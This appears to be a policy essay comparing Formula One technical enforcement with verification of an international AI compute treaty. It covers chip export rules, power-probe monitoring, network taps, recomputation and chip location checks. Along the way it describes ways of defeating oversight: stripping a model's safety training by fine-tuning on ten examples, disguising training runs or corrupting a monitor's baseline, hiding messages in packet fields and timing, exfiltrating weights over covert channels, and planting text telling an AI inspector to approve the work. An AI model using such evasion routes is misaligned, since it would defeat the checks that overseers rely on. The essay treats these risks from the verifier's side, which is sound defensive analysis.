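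The nearest proven case is the 2019 Japanese Grand Prix, where both Renaults lost their results for using a pre-set system to adjust brake balance, the split of braking between front and rear wheels. The FIA found no breach of the technical regulations, but treated the system as a driver aid under the sporting regulations. In *Grosjean*, the driver Romain Grosjean says that the team was already using it at the 2015 Belgian Grand Prix, when it raced as Lotus. If so, four years passed before the team was penalised for it.

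The clean record on traction control is a little less reassuring than it looks, since undetected cheating would leave the same record. It is still much better than the record of the 1990s, when inspectors found launch control in Benetton's code and rumours of cheating persisted. The later disputes were mostly about how far teams could push permitted settings.

### Chips built to fit export rules

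Nvidia has approached US export rules much as Red Bull approached Article 5.5.3. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began to require a licence for sales to China of chips with both a connection speed of at least 600 gigabytes a second and a processing score of at least 4,800. The score is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 reached both thresholds. By November Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power but a connection speed of 400 gigabytes a second. Nvidia told Reuters that nobody could program the chip to exceed the limit.

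Even if that was true, buyers could still use such chips to train powerful models. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. Its engineers coped with the slower connections partly by reserving 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication, according to DeepSeek's technical report of December 2024. The model had 37 billion active weights and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. At the usual estimate of six operations per active weight per token, the main run took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than three times the cap in MIRI's draft treaty.

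In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the connection test, so slow links no longer exempted a chip. Nvidia then designed the H20, which performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Its score of 2,368 was just below one of the new thresholds, 2,400. But its memory was faster than the H100's, which matters a great deal for running a finished model. The US government imposed a licence requirement on the H20 in April 2025, then let sales resume that summer.

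Each amendment dealt with the previous design, but the rule covering the A800 came about a year after the chip appeared. The Commerce Department could not recall the chips that Nvidia had already sold, whereas the FIA could make Red Bull load a different map at the next race.

### An approved model in new uses

An AI developer can also change what an approved model does after training. It can fine-tune the model on new examples, give it tools such as web search, or run more copies. A limit on the size of training runs may not prevent any of this.

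Fine-tuning a model of 100 billion weights on 10 million tokens takes about 6 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the 10^23 FLOP at which MIRI's draft prohibits further training. Some changes need far less compute. In their 2023 paper *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues overcame the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents.

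Tools and better instructions can improve a model without changing its weights. In their 2023 paper *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*, Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated how much extra training compute would have raised benchmark scores as much as such improvements did. Most of the improvements matched more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some matched more than a twentyfold increase. On that estimate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, the most the draft allows, could perform some tasks as well as one trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

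The number of copies of a model can matter as much as the quality of each one, and running more copies adds nothing to the computation used to train it. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, a computer-checked proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with tools, found it in 88 hours. If every agent ran the whole time, that would equal about a century of continuous work by one agent.

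A flexHEG module could block fine-tuned versions of a model by running only weights with an approved signature, provided it also checked any small add-on weights loaded beside the originals. This check would not detect whether the developer had added tools or run more copies, because neither changes the weights.

Limits on the links between chips would not help much either, because agents can cooperate by exchanging text. If 10,000 agents each wrote 100 tokens a second, at four bytes a token, they would produce only 4 megabytes a second. One training update to a model with 100 billion weights can involve 200 gigabytes of gradients. A link too slow for training could therefore still carry the text of a large team of agents.

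### Narrower ranges, rules on purpose and fast amendment

The FIA's clearest rules on settings are numerical ranges. An inspector applied the 2 per cent limit by comparing two curves, without needing to know what the team was trying to achieve. The FIA also restricts how often teams can change the control programs they have been allowed to write since 2014. Teams may use five versions of each program in 2026 and three a season from 2028, not counting bug fixes.

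For AI, a regulator could approve a whole configuration, including the exact weights, the available tools and the computing power that one customer may use at a time. Limiting computing power would be easier than counting copies, because one chip can serve many copies at once. Customers might still split their work between accounts, and many legitimate businesses would find a fixed list of tools too restrictive.

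Fine-tuning is harder to limit to a permitted range. A 2 per cent change in torque has a predictable effect on a car, but there is no comparable way to predict how much a change in a model's weights will alter its behaviour. Qi and colleagues changed a model's behaviour substantially by fine-tuning it on only ten examples. Each fine-tuned version would probably need its own safety tests.

If users misuse a permitted function, a rule can limit the purposes for which they may use it. Formula One's 2026 rules require cars to reduce electric power gradually, usually by 50 kilowatts per second, as they approach the timing line on a qualifying lap. The rules also let a team protect the electric motor by shutting it down in an emergency. PlanetF1's *FIA bans fresh Mercedes, Red Bull engine trick with new technical directive* (2026) reports that Mercedes and Red Bull used the emergency shutdown to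 avoid the gradual reduction, which gave them an advantage of about 50 to 100 kilowatts. The motor then stayed off for 60 seconds, but that hardly mattered on the slow lap that followed. After rivals complained, the FIA kept the function but restricted it to real emergencies.

The FIA can enforce that distinction fairly easily, because a team would struggle to explain repeated emergencies at the end of fast laps. But in 2011 Renault had a plausible engineering reason for its settings, and the FIA struggled to reject it. Purpose will often be just as hard to judge in AI. A company searching its own software for flaws and an attacker searching someone else's might use the same model, tools and number of copies. To tell them apart, the verifier would have to see what the agents were working on, which a developer would have strong reasons to keep secret.

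Fast amendment has worked better for the FIA, though its directives have met some resistance. RaceFans (2020) quotes Otmar Szafnauer, who ran the Racing Point team, as saying that directives "aren't really the law", while Guenther Steiner of Haas considered them binding. An AI agreement could avoid that dispute by giving a named body power to make temporary changes, as MIRI's draft does for its training thresholds. Such changes would suit deployment better than chip design, because an operator can remove a tool or run fewer copies without replacing hardware.

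Somebody still has to notice the problem first. Bauer could compare Red Bull's map with earlier ones because the FIA could read the settings. Its analysts check every team's configuration before each race and before each session. An AI verifier that received only hashes could not compare settings in this way.

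## Measuring behaviour independently of the sealed unit

The FIA can read a car's settings to learn what the engine should do, but it needs measurements to learn what the engine did on the track. If those measurements came only from the ECU, anything that made the ECU record false data could also mislead the FIA, so the FIA takes some readings with its own equipment.

### A second calculation of engine speed

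In 2012 the standard ECU limited every engine to 18,000 revolutions per minute (rpm). According to the FIA's appendix for that year, a separate box, the Safety Data Recorder, also calculated engine speed, and the FIA used the logs of both to investigate over-revving. The recorder averaged the speed over each engine cycle, which is two turns of the crankshaft. At 18,000 rpm a cycle lasts about 6.7 milliseconds, so the recorder produced 150 readings a second.

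The two calculations weren't fully independent, because the recorder took its crankshaft signal from the ECU's outputs. The recorder could reveal that an ECU had miscalculated the speed or failed to apply the limit, but not that a sensor had given a wrong reading. Averaging also hid any rise in speed that reversed within a single cycle. Seven years later, rivals suspected Ferrari of exploiting much shorter gaps in a different measurement.

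### The suspicion about Ferrari's fuel flow

In 2019 Formula One's rules limited each engine to 100 kilograms of fuel an hour. All the fuel had to pass through a single meter inside the tank. A supplier chosen by the FIA built the meter to the FIA's specification. An engine that could get more fuel past the meter would produce more power.

Ferrari's cars were unusually fast on the straights that year, and some rivals suspected that the team was evading the meter. RaceFans reported that the meter took about 2,200 readings a second, and that one theory involved "aliasing", in which a fast-changing signal looks slower or steadier than it is because the readings are too far apart. A technician told the site that the trick might add as much as 50 horsepower.

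In an invented example, the meter takes a reading every half millisecond. The fuel system delivers 100 kg/h around each reading and 120 kg/h in between, for equal lengths of time.

| Time (milliseconds) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual flow (kg/h) | 100 | 120 | 100 | 120 | 100 |
| Meter reading (kg/h) | 100 | None | 100 | None | 100 |

The engine receives an average of 110 kg/h of fuel, but every meter reading is exactly at the limit. *TECH TUESDAY*, an article on Formula One's website, describes a variant in which a pulsing electrical signal interferes with the meter.

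Teams that suspect a rival often ask the FIA whether a hypothetical system would be legal. On 22 October Red Bull's chief engineer, Paul Monaghan, asked about three possible ways of exceeding the limit between readings. Nikolas Tombazis, the FIA's head of single-seater technical matters, replied that all three would be illegal. He cited a rule against any device or procedure that increases the flow after the measurement point, according to Autosport's *Red Bull gets F1 fuel flow rule clarification amid Ferrari intrigue*. The FIA sent the answer to every team as a technical directive during the United States Grand Prix weekend.

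After the Brazilian Grand Prix in November, the FIA examined three cars' fuel systems. Autosport's *F1 fuel legality push intensifies as FIA adds extra sensor for 2020* reported that one was believed to come from a Ferrari, another from a team that bought Ferrari's engines, and the third from a car with a different make of engine. That week the FIA issued its third directive in four weeks, requiring every car to carry a second fuel-flow sensor from 2020.

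Ferrari denied any wrongdoing throughout. Its team principal, Mattia Binotto, said in Brazil that Ferrari had not changed the way it ran its engine since the start of the season. Ferrari's advantage on the straights shrank around the time of the directives, but a car's top speed also depends on its wings and the circuit, so the timing is weak evidence about Ferrari's fuel system.

### A settlement without a finding

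On 28 February 2020 the FIA announced that it had finished analysing Ferrari's engine and had "reached a settlement with the team", the terms of which would stay private. Autosport's *FIA reaches Ferrari "settlement" after 2019 F1 engine investigation* noted that the FIA did not say in its announcement that the engine had fully complied with the rules. The FIA did say that it and Ferrari had agreed technical commitments to improve the monitoring of all engines.

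Seven rival teams, none of which used Ferrari engines, objected in a joint statement on 4 March. The FIA (2020) replied the next day and gave more detail than in its original announcement. It said its investigation had led it to suspect that the engine did not always operate within the rules, and that it was "not fully satisfied" with Ferrari's explanations. It had settled because a long case might have failed, given "the material impossibility to provide the unequivocal evidence of a breach". It added that its disciplinary rules made the terms confidential.

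The FIA therefore suspected Ferrari but did not establish that the team had broken any rule. Its statement does not mention fuel flow. Rivals and journalists made the link to Red Bull's three scenarios, and no team tested it by lodging a formal protest. The Race's *The “robust” legality crackdown in F1’s engine saga* points out that the FIA never said its directives were a response to Ferrari. Because the terms were secret, rivals couldn't tell whether Ferrari had paid any penalty.

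In 1994 the FIA could at least show that Benetton's software contained launch control. If the aliasing theory was right, the FIA had less evidence in 2019, because its only meter took no readings when fuel flow exceeded the limit. Seizing the fuel system afterwards might have shown what it was capable of, but not how much fuel had flowed between readings.

### The second meter

The new meter took readings at random intervals, so a team could not time its pulses to avoid them. With the invented figures above, each reading would have an even chance of landing on a pulse, and the chance of ten in a row missing would be about one in a thousand.

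The FIA also took control of the data. F1 Insider reported that the new meter sat downstream of the existing one and connected privately to the FIA's Safety Data Recorder. The FIA allocated a new meter to each car at the start of an event and collected it at the end. The meter encrypted its readings, which gave the FIA authentic data that teams could not see, according to the trade magazine PMW. A team could still read the older meter, but matching its fuel system to that meter would no longer help. The FIA expected to keep two sensors from 2021 onward, according to *F1 details standard fuel-flow meter requirements for 2021*.

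### Measuring an AI chip from outside

The operator's software reads the power and memory figures that Nvidia's chips report, so a dishonest operator could invent them or replay figures from permitted work. Attestation also depends on the chip's own security. A sensor that the verifier owns avoids both problems, much as the FIA's meter does.

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* tested such a sensor on one Nvidia H200. The researchers clamped a probe around the chip's power cables and took ten million readings a second while the chip ran 17 different AI models. They then disguised training in four ways. For three of the four, a detector built without examples of that disguise still identified the training at least 99 per cent of the time.

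The fourth disguise, which mixed small weight updates into long stretches of ordinary question-answering, was harder to detect, and the detector caught it between 48 and 88 per cent of the time. Adding a check for the brief dip in power during a weight update raised this to at least 98 per cent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent, so even a cheat who escaped detection would need more chips or more time.

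Kimpson ran a similar probe for a day while the chip switched between permitted work and 188 hidden training sessions, each lasting from five seconds to four minutes. The monitor detected every session, typically within about three seconds. But an operator can prevent it from detecting hidden training by corrupting its recording of permitted work.

Kimpson set the alarm threshold so that 5 per cent of the windows in one part of the recording would exceed it. Adding just 18 five-second windows of training to the 340 already there raised the threshold so much that the monitor completely missed one kind of hidden training. There were no extra alarms on permitted work that might have revealed the problem. The monitor also still recognised undisguised training, so a verifier who tested it with undisguised training would have thought it was working.

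Aliasing affects these probes too. Kimpson's took about 200,000 readings a second without a filter to remove faster changes. The resulting distortion was slight during training, but when the chip was idle it could be up to 13 times as large as the real signal.

Both experiments used a single chip, and Kimpson's model had only 168 million weights. Kimpson also didn't test the detector against an operator who keeps adjusting the disguise until it works. A verifier would have to guard the probes as well, probably with people permanently on site.

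### Recording traffic and repeating the work

A power probe can distinguish training from deployment, but it can't identify the model or the data. For that, the verifier needs evidence of the computation itself. Cankaya's system overview for MIRI proposes to collect it from the data centre's network, in seven steps:

1. The two sides isolate a group of servers so that data can enter and leave only through monitored cables. For a deployed model, the group might contain a few hundred AI chips.
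2. A network tap hashes the traffic in batches, without interpreting the contents, and sends the verifier only the hashes.
3. An optical splitter gives the prover the same hashes. The prover recalculates them to check that the tap is not leaking anything else.
4. The prover keeps the original data and writes a manifest, which says what each stretch of traffic was, such as the answer to a particular request.
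5. The verifier later chooses some hashes at random. The prover has to put the matching data into a secure checking facility inside its own data centre.
6. At least three separate groups of computers check the data against the hashes and repeat the work. The prover trusts one group, the verifier another, and a third party the last.
7. If the groups agree, the facility releases a short verdict to both sides.

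The hashes commit the prover to a record before it knows which parts the verifier will check. If the prover cannot produce data that matches a hash, it fails outright. If the data matches but repeating the work gives a different result, the two sides investigate, because the cause could be a technical fault. If the groups of computers disagree with one another, the facility releases nothing until someone finds out why.

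Repeating AI work at a reasonable speed takes AI chips, so the problem of trusting the manufacturer returns. Cankaya proposes giving the chip the inputs but not the result the prover claimed, so that a rigged chip can't fake a matching answer. A much simpler device, which the verifier does trust, then compares the chip's result with the claimed one.

The prover might also hide messages in traffic that looks ordinary. Network packets contain fields that a sender can fill almost freely, such as a connection's starting sequence number. In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, a gateway overwrites these fields with random numbers that the two sides generate together, so that neither can choose them. The gateway also changes the packets' timing, because a pattern of delays could carry a message.

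Although the taps cannot stop hidden work, they make its results hard to take out. Cankaya thinks defences could realistically keep secret channels, such as radio signals or fluctuations in the power supply, below about a kilobit a second. At one kilobit a second, smuggling out a model of 100 billion weights, at one byte each, would take about 25 years, while a page of 3,000 characters would take 24 seconds. The taps would therefore be much better at preventing someone from removing a secretly trained model than at preventing them from using it to answer a few important questions.

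Monitoring training is also more expensive than monitoring deployment because the chips in a training run exchange far more data. The verifier would have to isolate a much larger group of chips or tap the very fast links between them.

### How many checks the verifier needs

Random checks of the record follow the same arithmetic as random inspections of chips. Suppose the verifier divides the recorded work into segments and gives each a 1 per cent chance of being checked, and suppose a check always exposes a false claim. The prover's chance of escaping then falls quickly as the number of illicit segments rises:

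| Illicit segments | Chance of escaping every check | Chance that at least one check catches the prover |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1% |
| 30 | 74% | 26% |
| 300 | 5% | 95% |
| 700 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

The chance of catching an illicit run depends heavily on how segments are defined. On the earlier assumptions, a thousand H100s would take about 29 days, or roughly 700 hours, to reach the cap in MIRI's draft treaty. If each segment covers one hour for the whole cluster, the verifier is almost certain to catch the run. But 100,000 H100s would reach the cap in about seven hours, leaving only seven illicit segments and a 7 per cent chance of catching the run.

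The verifier can fix this by dividing the work by chip group as well as by hour. With 500 chips per group, the seven-hour run covers 1,400 segments, and the chance of it going undetected is less than one in a million.

A verifier can instead fix the total number of checks. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record if 0.1 per cent of the records are false. This holds however many records there are, so a larger data centre does not need more checks. But 0.1 per cent of a larger data centre's work is more computing. In one with 200,000 H100s, it would be the work of 200 chips, which could reach 10^24 FLOP in about five months, so the verifier would have to keep checking throughout that time.

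Checking a random sample of requests with zero-knowledge proofs might eventually make the secure facility unnecessary. These proofs show mathematically, without revealing the data, that a computation was done correctly. With the method Cankaya cites, proving one pass through a model of 13 billion weights took an AI chip 803 seconds, which is far too slow to cover every request. But an operator with 200,000 chips could set aside 100 of them to prove about 11,000 randomly chosen requests a day. If every proof succeeded, the verifier could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of that day's requests broke the rules.

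### Results that do not repeat exactly

All this assumes that repeating a computation gives the same result, but with AI models it often doesn't. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which Thinking Machines Lab ran the same request through the same model 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. The model was supposed to choose the most likely next word every time, so the differences did not come from deliberate randomness.

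The differences in output came from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the other 0.4 still leaves 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. AI chips add many numbers in parallel, and the order can depend on the software and on how many requests the chip is handling at once. A tiny rounding difference can change one word of a model's output, and every later word may then change too.

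If the verifier tolerates small differences, the provider can use them to hide messages or unreported work. Karvonen and colleagues limit this by having both parties use the same random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices, so that only rounding can make their results differ. The verifier also checks each token (a word or part of a word) against the provider's own text up to that point, so that one difference doesn't affect later tokens. More than 98 per cent of tokens then matched exactly. Within 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly detect a provider that had substituted a cheaper, compressed version of the model.

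Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, removes the differences altogether. Most of the apparent randomness disappears if the prover records the type of chip, the exact model, the software versions, how the work was split between chips and how many requests each chip processed together. Only the last of these changes constantly, and recording it takes one extra number for each pass through the model. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduced calculations from four types of Nvidia chip bit for bit, so the verifier might not need the same hardware as the prover.

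The exceptions were some routines for compressed models, which add numbers in whatever order they arrive, but a prover could avoid using these routines. The larger gap is that both papers tested finished models answering requests. Nobody has yet shown the same precision for a frontier training run spread over thousands of chips.

### False alarms

Kimpson's test produced only one false alarm, which is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but if each of 100,000 chips produced one every 8.8 hours, there would be more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. A verifier would have to combine readings from many chips, or require confirmation from another kind of sensor, before sending anyone to investigate.

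Recomputation should produce fewer false alarms, but each could be more serious. Cankaya notes that a failed check could result from cheating, a flaw in the checking software or a cosmic ray that changed a single bit. The agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every fault as a violation, but accepting every excuse would let a cheat always blame a malfunction. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that ends by attributing the problem to either error or malice.

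The FIA had no such procedure in 2019. However intrusively it investigated Ferrari, it could not prove its suspicion or dismiss it. An AI verifier with stored records would be in a better position because it could examine more of the original data later.

### Judging what the work was for

Cankaya considers running an approved model for a forbidden purpose the hardest violation to detect. The hashes would match, the model would be on the approved list, and the repeated work would give the right result. Someone would have to read the requests and answers to see that anything was wrong.

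Cankaya expects AI systems to do most of the reading inside the secure facility, because there would be millions of pieces of work to screen each day. In one demonstration, a version of Anthropic's model Claude used power, memory and temperature data to judge whether a chip was training a model, and how big the model was. Recognising a disguised influence campaign or cyberattack is much harder. The prover could also plant text in the data that instructs the AI inspector to approve it.

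The inspector's own reports could leak secrets as well. A protocol called Agentic Witnessing limits the inspector to answering "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". That protects the prover, but gives the verifier little information when the answer is "unsure".

Keeping the records helps here too. The verifier can run better screening software on old data, so a cheat has to fool future inspectors as well as current ones.

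### Combining different kinds of evidence

No single measurement covers all these cases. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, three based on hardware and three on people. They think that a full version of any one layer could verify compliance on its own, and that several together would make up for one another's weaknesses.

| Layer | What it contributes | Main weakness |
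|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Detailed logs of each chip's activity | The verifier may not trust the supplier |
| Network taps | Data that passes between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors, such as power meters | A check that declared work accounts for all the computing | Probably needs separate trusted computers for the analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff who know of a violation | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
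| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Evidence that does not need the prover's cooperation | Other countries cannot easily check it |

The layers that rely on people could start soonest. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the hardware layers until much more research is done. Formula One also relies on people. The public case against Ferrari began with rival engineers who thought its car was too fast, and Red Bull wrote to the FIA indicating where to look. A state's AI programme would have no competitors working beside it, but it would employ many people who might disclose what it was doing.

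The scheme in the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* concentrates on the hardware and sends the complex checks to a data centre that both sides trust. Cankaya would instead put the checking facilities inside the prover's own data centres. That keeps secrets on site, but every extra facility is another place from which they could leak.

The Oxford report forecasts that states could verify such rules after about five years of serious effort. Its assumptions are deliberately pessimistic. For instance, it assumes that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that the rules may have to cover secret military work. Finding undeclared data centres would require other methods.

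By the summer of 2026, Amodo Design was building a pilot that combined network taps with Karvonen and colleagues' method on a rack of H200s, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The startup Lucid Computing was running a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification equipment. That team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including the failures.

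## Finding hardware outside the regime

Seals, attestations and network taps work only on chips that the verifier knows about. The FIA hardly has this problem because only about twenty cars race, and each must come to the circuit for inspection with a standard ECU fitted.

An AI developer with unregistered chips can train a model that works as well as one trained on registered chips. The developer can then use the model in secret, or copy it to ordinary servers without saying where it came from.

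In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Of the 34 kinds of measure they list, 15 deal with chips already being monitored, 11 with controlling new chips and 8 with finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the computing needed for a violation falls, because a small data centre looks much like any other building and there are far more small buildings to check.

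### Where undeclared compute could come from

The largest possible source of hardware outside the regime is chips that companies bought before any rule existed. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. Epoch AI put the world's stock at 20.2 million frontier AI chips and could trace 15.7 million of them to specific companies. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming owners, and the remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown buyers.

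Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may also be unknown. Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres, which covers only the largest sites, accounts for just 15 per cent of the chips. A government with access to sales records and building permits could account for many more. Most owners would presumably declare their chips when an agreement began, but the verifier would struggle to find the undeclared ones, because hundreds of thousands of chips, and perhaps millions, have no known owner.

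Smuggling is the best-documented way for chips to disappear after sale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, in breach of US export controls. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, so a faster chip counts as more than one. That would be about 3 per cent of the world's stock and a third of China's AI computing power. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

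Epoch AI estimated the amount of computing hardware smuggled into China in two ways. It added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say have been diverted or gone missing, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected smuggling. It also multiplied the number of dealers in China by the volume each seemed to handle. The central estimates were 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents. They are fairly close, but both depend heavily on guesses. Epoch AI thought the share of smuggling that is detected could be anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent.

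Two cases make up about nine-tenths of the alleged diversion. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a front company that passed servers on to China. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at the company's sites. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations, and some of the missing chips may never have reached China. Still, comparing a delivery record with an on-site count revealed the Megaspeed gap, and the FIA can do the same check for every ECU in an afternoon.

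A country could also make its own chips outside an agreement. US officials estimated that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could produce no more than about 200,000 advanced chips in 2025, and its best chip was roughly comparable to the H100. Those 200,000 chips would be about 1 per cent of the world's stock, but the same number of H100s working together would reach 10^24 FLOP, the cap in MIRI's draft treaty, in less than four hours.

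If China joined the agreement, inspectors could monitor its chip factories. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today. ASML makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used to print the finest circuits, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. A secret factory would be more practical if less advanced chips were enough to violate the agreement, but it would still be bigger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

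Satellites can spot a large data centre by its cooling equipment. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, this works reliably for sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for around 10,000 H100s, but may fail for smaller ones. At the earlier rate of 3.4 × 10^19 FLOP a day for each H100, a site of that size would reach MIRI's cap in three days. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips each and combine several of them in one training run. They add that the work chips can do per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. If that continues, in three years a 10-megawatt site will be able to match 41,000 of today's H100s. They therefore recommend tracking the chips rather than searching for the buildings.

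Consumer hardware is a smaller worry for now. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, found evidence that Chinese organisations already use American gaming chips, which are largely exempt from export controls, for AI work. Linking enough of them for a frontier training run would be much harder. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports an estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers. The largest decentralised training run so far reached only about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale, and it used specialised AI chips. A state could hardly use that many phones and computers in secret, but a few thousand gaming cards in a warehouse would attract much less attention.

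### How a chip can show where it is

Tracking chips after sale requires some way to check that they are where their owners say. The most promising method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message:

1. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that no other chip has, and returns it immediately.
3. The landmark checks the signature and measures the delay. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the message has to go both ways, so each millisecond of delay allows a distance of at most 150 kilometres.

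Suppose an exporter has a licence to send a chip to Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres from a landmark in Singapore. If the chip's reply to a message from the landmark arrives 4 milliseconds after the message was sent, the chip is within 600 kilometres of Singapore. It cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds at the speed of light in a vacuum, and longer through optical fibre.

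A chip's owner can delay its reply but cannot make it travel faster than light, so a fast reply proves that the chip is nearby. A slow reply may mean only that the network was busy. The method also works badly near borders, because a chip just inside a forbidden country gives almost the same delay as one just outside.

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* concludes that the method is much less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and precise enough to enforce export controls. It found that the method could be implemented in software alone and would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

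The signature is the weak point, because if the owner extracts the secret key, a small computer in Kuala Lumpur can sign responses as if it were a chip in Shenzhen. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by its physical quirks instead of a stored key. Their prototype recognised chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but only in small tests.

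*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, gives a less optimistic assessment. It compares methods by their accuracy and security, how well regulators could verify the results, and how easily regulators could repeat the checks. Timed messages did better than other ways of locating a chip remotely, and better than inventory software, video inspections or asking owners to post chips in for examination. They would also cost less than physical inspections as the number of chips grew. CSET recommends a central system of timed messages, with inspectors following up suspicious results.

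CSET expects the system to have a "feasible but non-trivial cost". This is more cautious than the IAPS figure, although CSET's proposal also includes inspections. CSET thinks the checks would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but it warns that location checks have serious shortcomings that have received too little attention. It wants a certified third party to run the servers, to reduce conflicts of interest, and a single body to track where each chip should be, even if the chip changes hands several times.

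That record matters because a smuggled chip's new owner can stop it from responding to location checks by disconnecting it from the internet, and can still train a model on it. The checks can then reveal that the chip is missing, but not where it went.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's checks

The US Congress is close to making location checks compulsory for exported AI chips. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and it has since become part of the annual defence bill. The negotiated text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December 2026. The South China Morning Post reported that it contains the Act and two other export-control bills, according to the Swedish site Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). On 9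 December the bill still needed final votes in both chambers, and Bloomberg expected Congress to approve the new controls within days. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had backed the chip measures for the first time the week before, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version of the Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March, which the negotiators may have changed. Within a year of the Act becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a security mechanism for every advanced chip exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks on whether anyone had diverted the chip. Companies would also have to report failed checks and any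 evidence of tampering they found.

The department could choose among several mechanisms, including timed messages and periodic audits at the buyer's site. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) explains that company statements are another option. The mechanisms vary greatly in strength, and a company's own statement is probably the weakest. Rehman, who has no legal training, points out that "periodic" does not mean unannounced, so an owner warned of an audit could move equipment before it began.

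The deadlines have also slipped. The original bill gave the department 180 days to require the first mechanisms. Under the March version, stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until four years after the Act passed. The department could, but would not have to, record the location and user of every exported chip. That record might be the most useful part of the Act for an international agreement, because a verifier cannot tell that a chip is missing without knowing where it should be.

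The Act would not cover chips that stay in the United States, and the March wording does not seem to cover chips that are already abroad and never move. It also would not stop a chip in the wrong place from working. *The Chip Security Act*, by the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, quotes a clause saying that the Act does not require anything that could hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The standard ECU will not run unapproved software, but a chip under this Act would only help the authorities find out that somebody had moved it.

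The chip industry has opposed the proposal. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia had been more positive in private. According to Newsroom America's summary of the interview, Foster recalled Nvidia's technical staff saying "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia never put this in writing and did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation. Foster has an interest in showing that the bill is practical.

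Nvidia's later actions make his account more believable. On 1 December the news agency IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) quoted an Nvidia announcement about "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Neoclouds outside the United States will have to verify the identity and location of their Nvidia products using Fleet Intelligence, the monitoring tool that Jensen Huang later described to the Senate, and the Commerce Department can then audit the results. Nvidia would have trouble arguing that location checks are infeasible while requiring some of its customers to use them.

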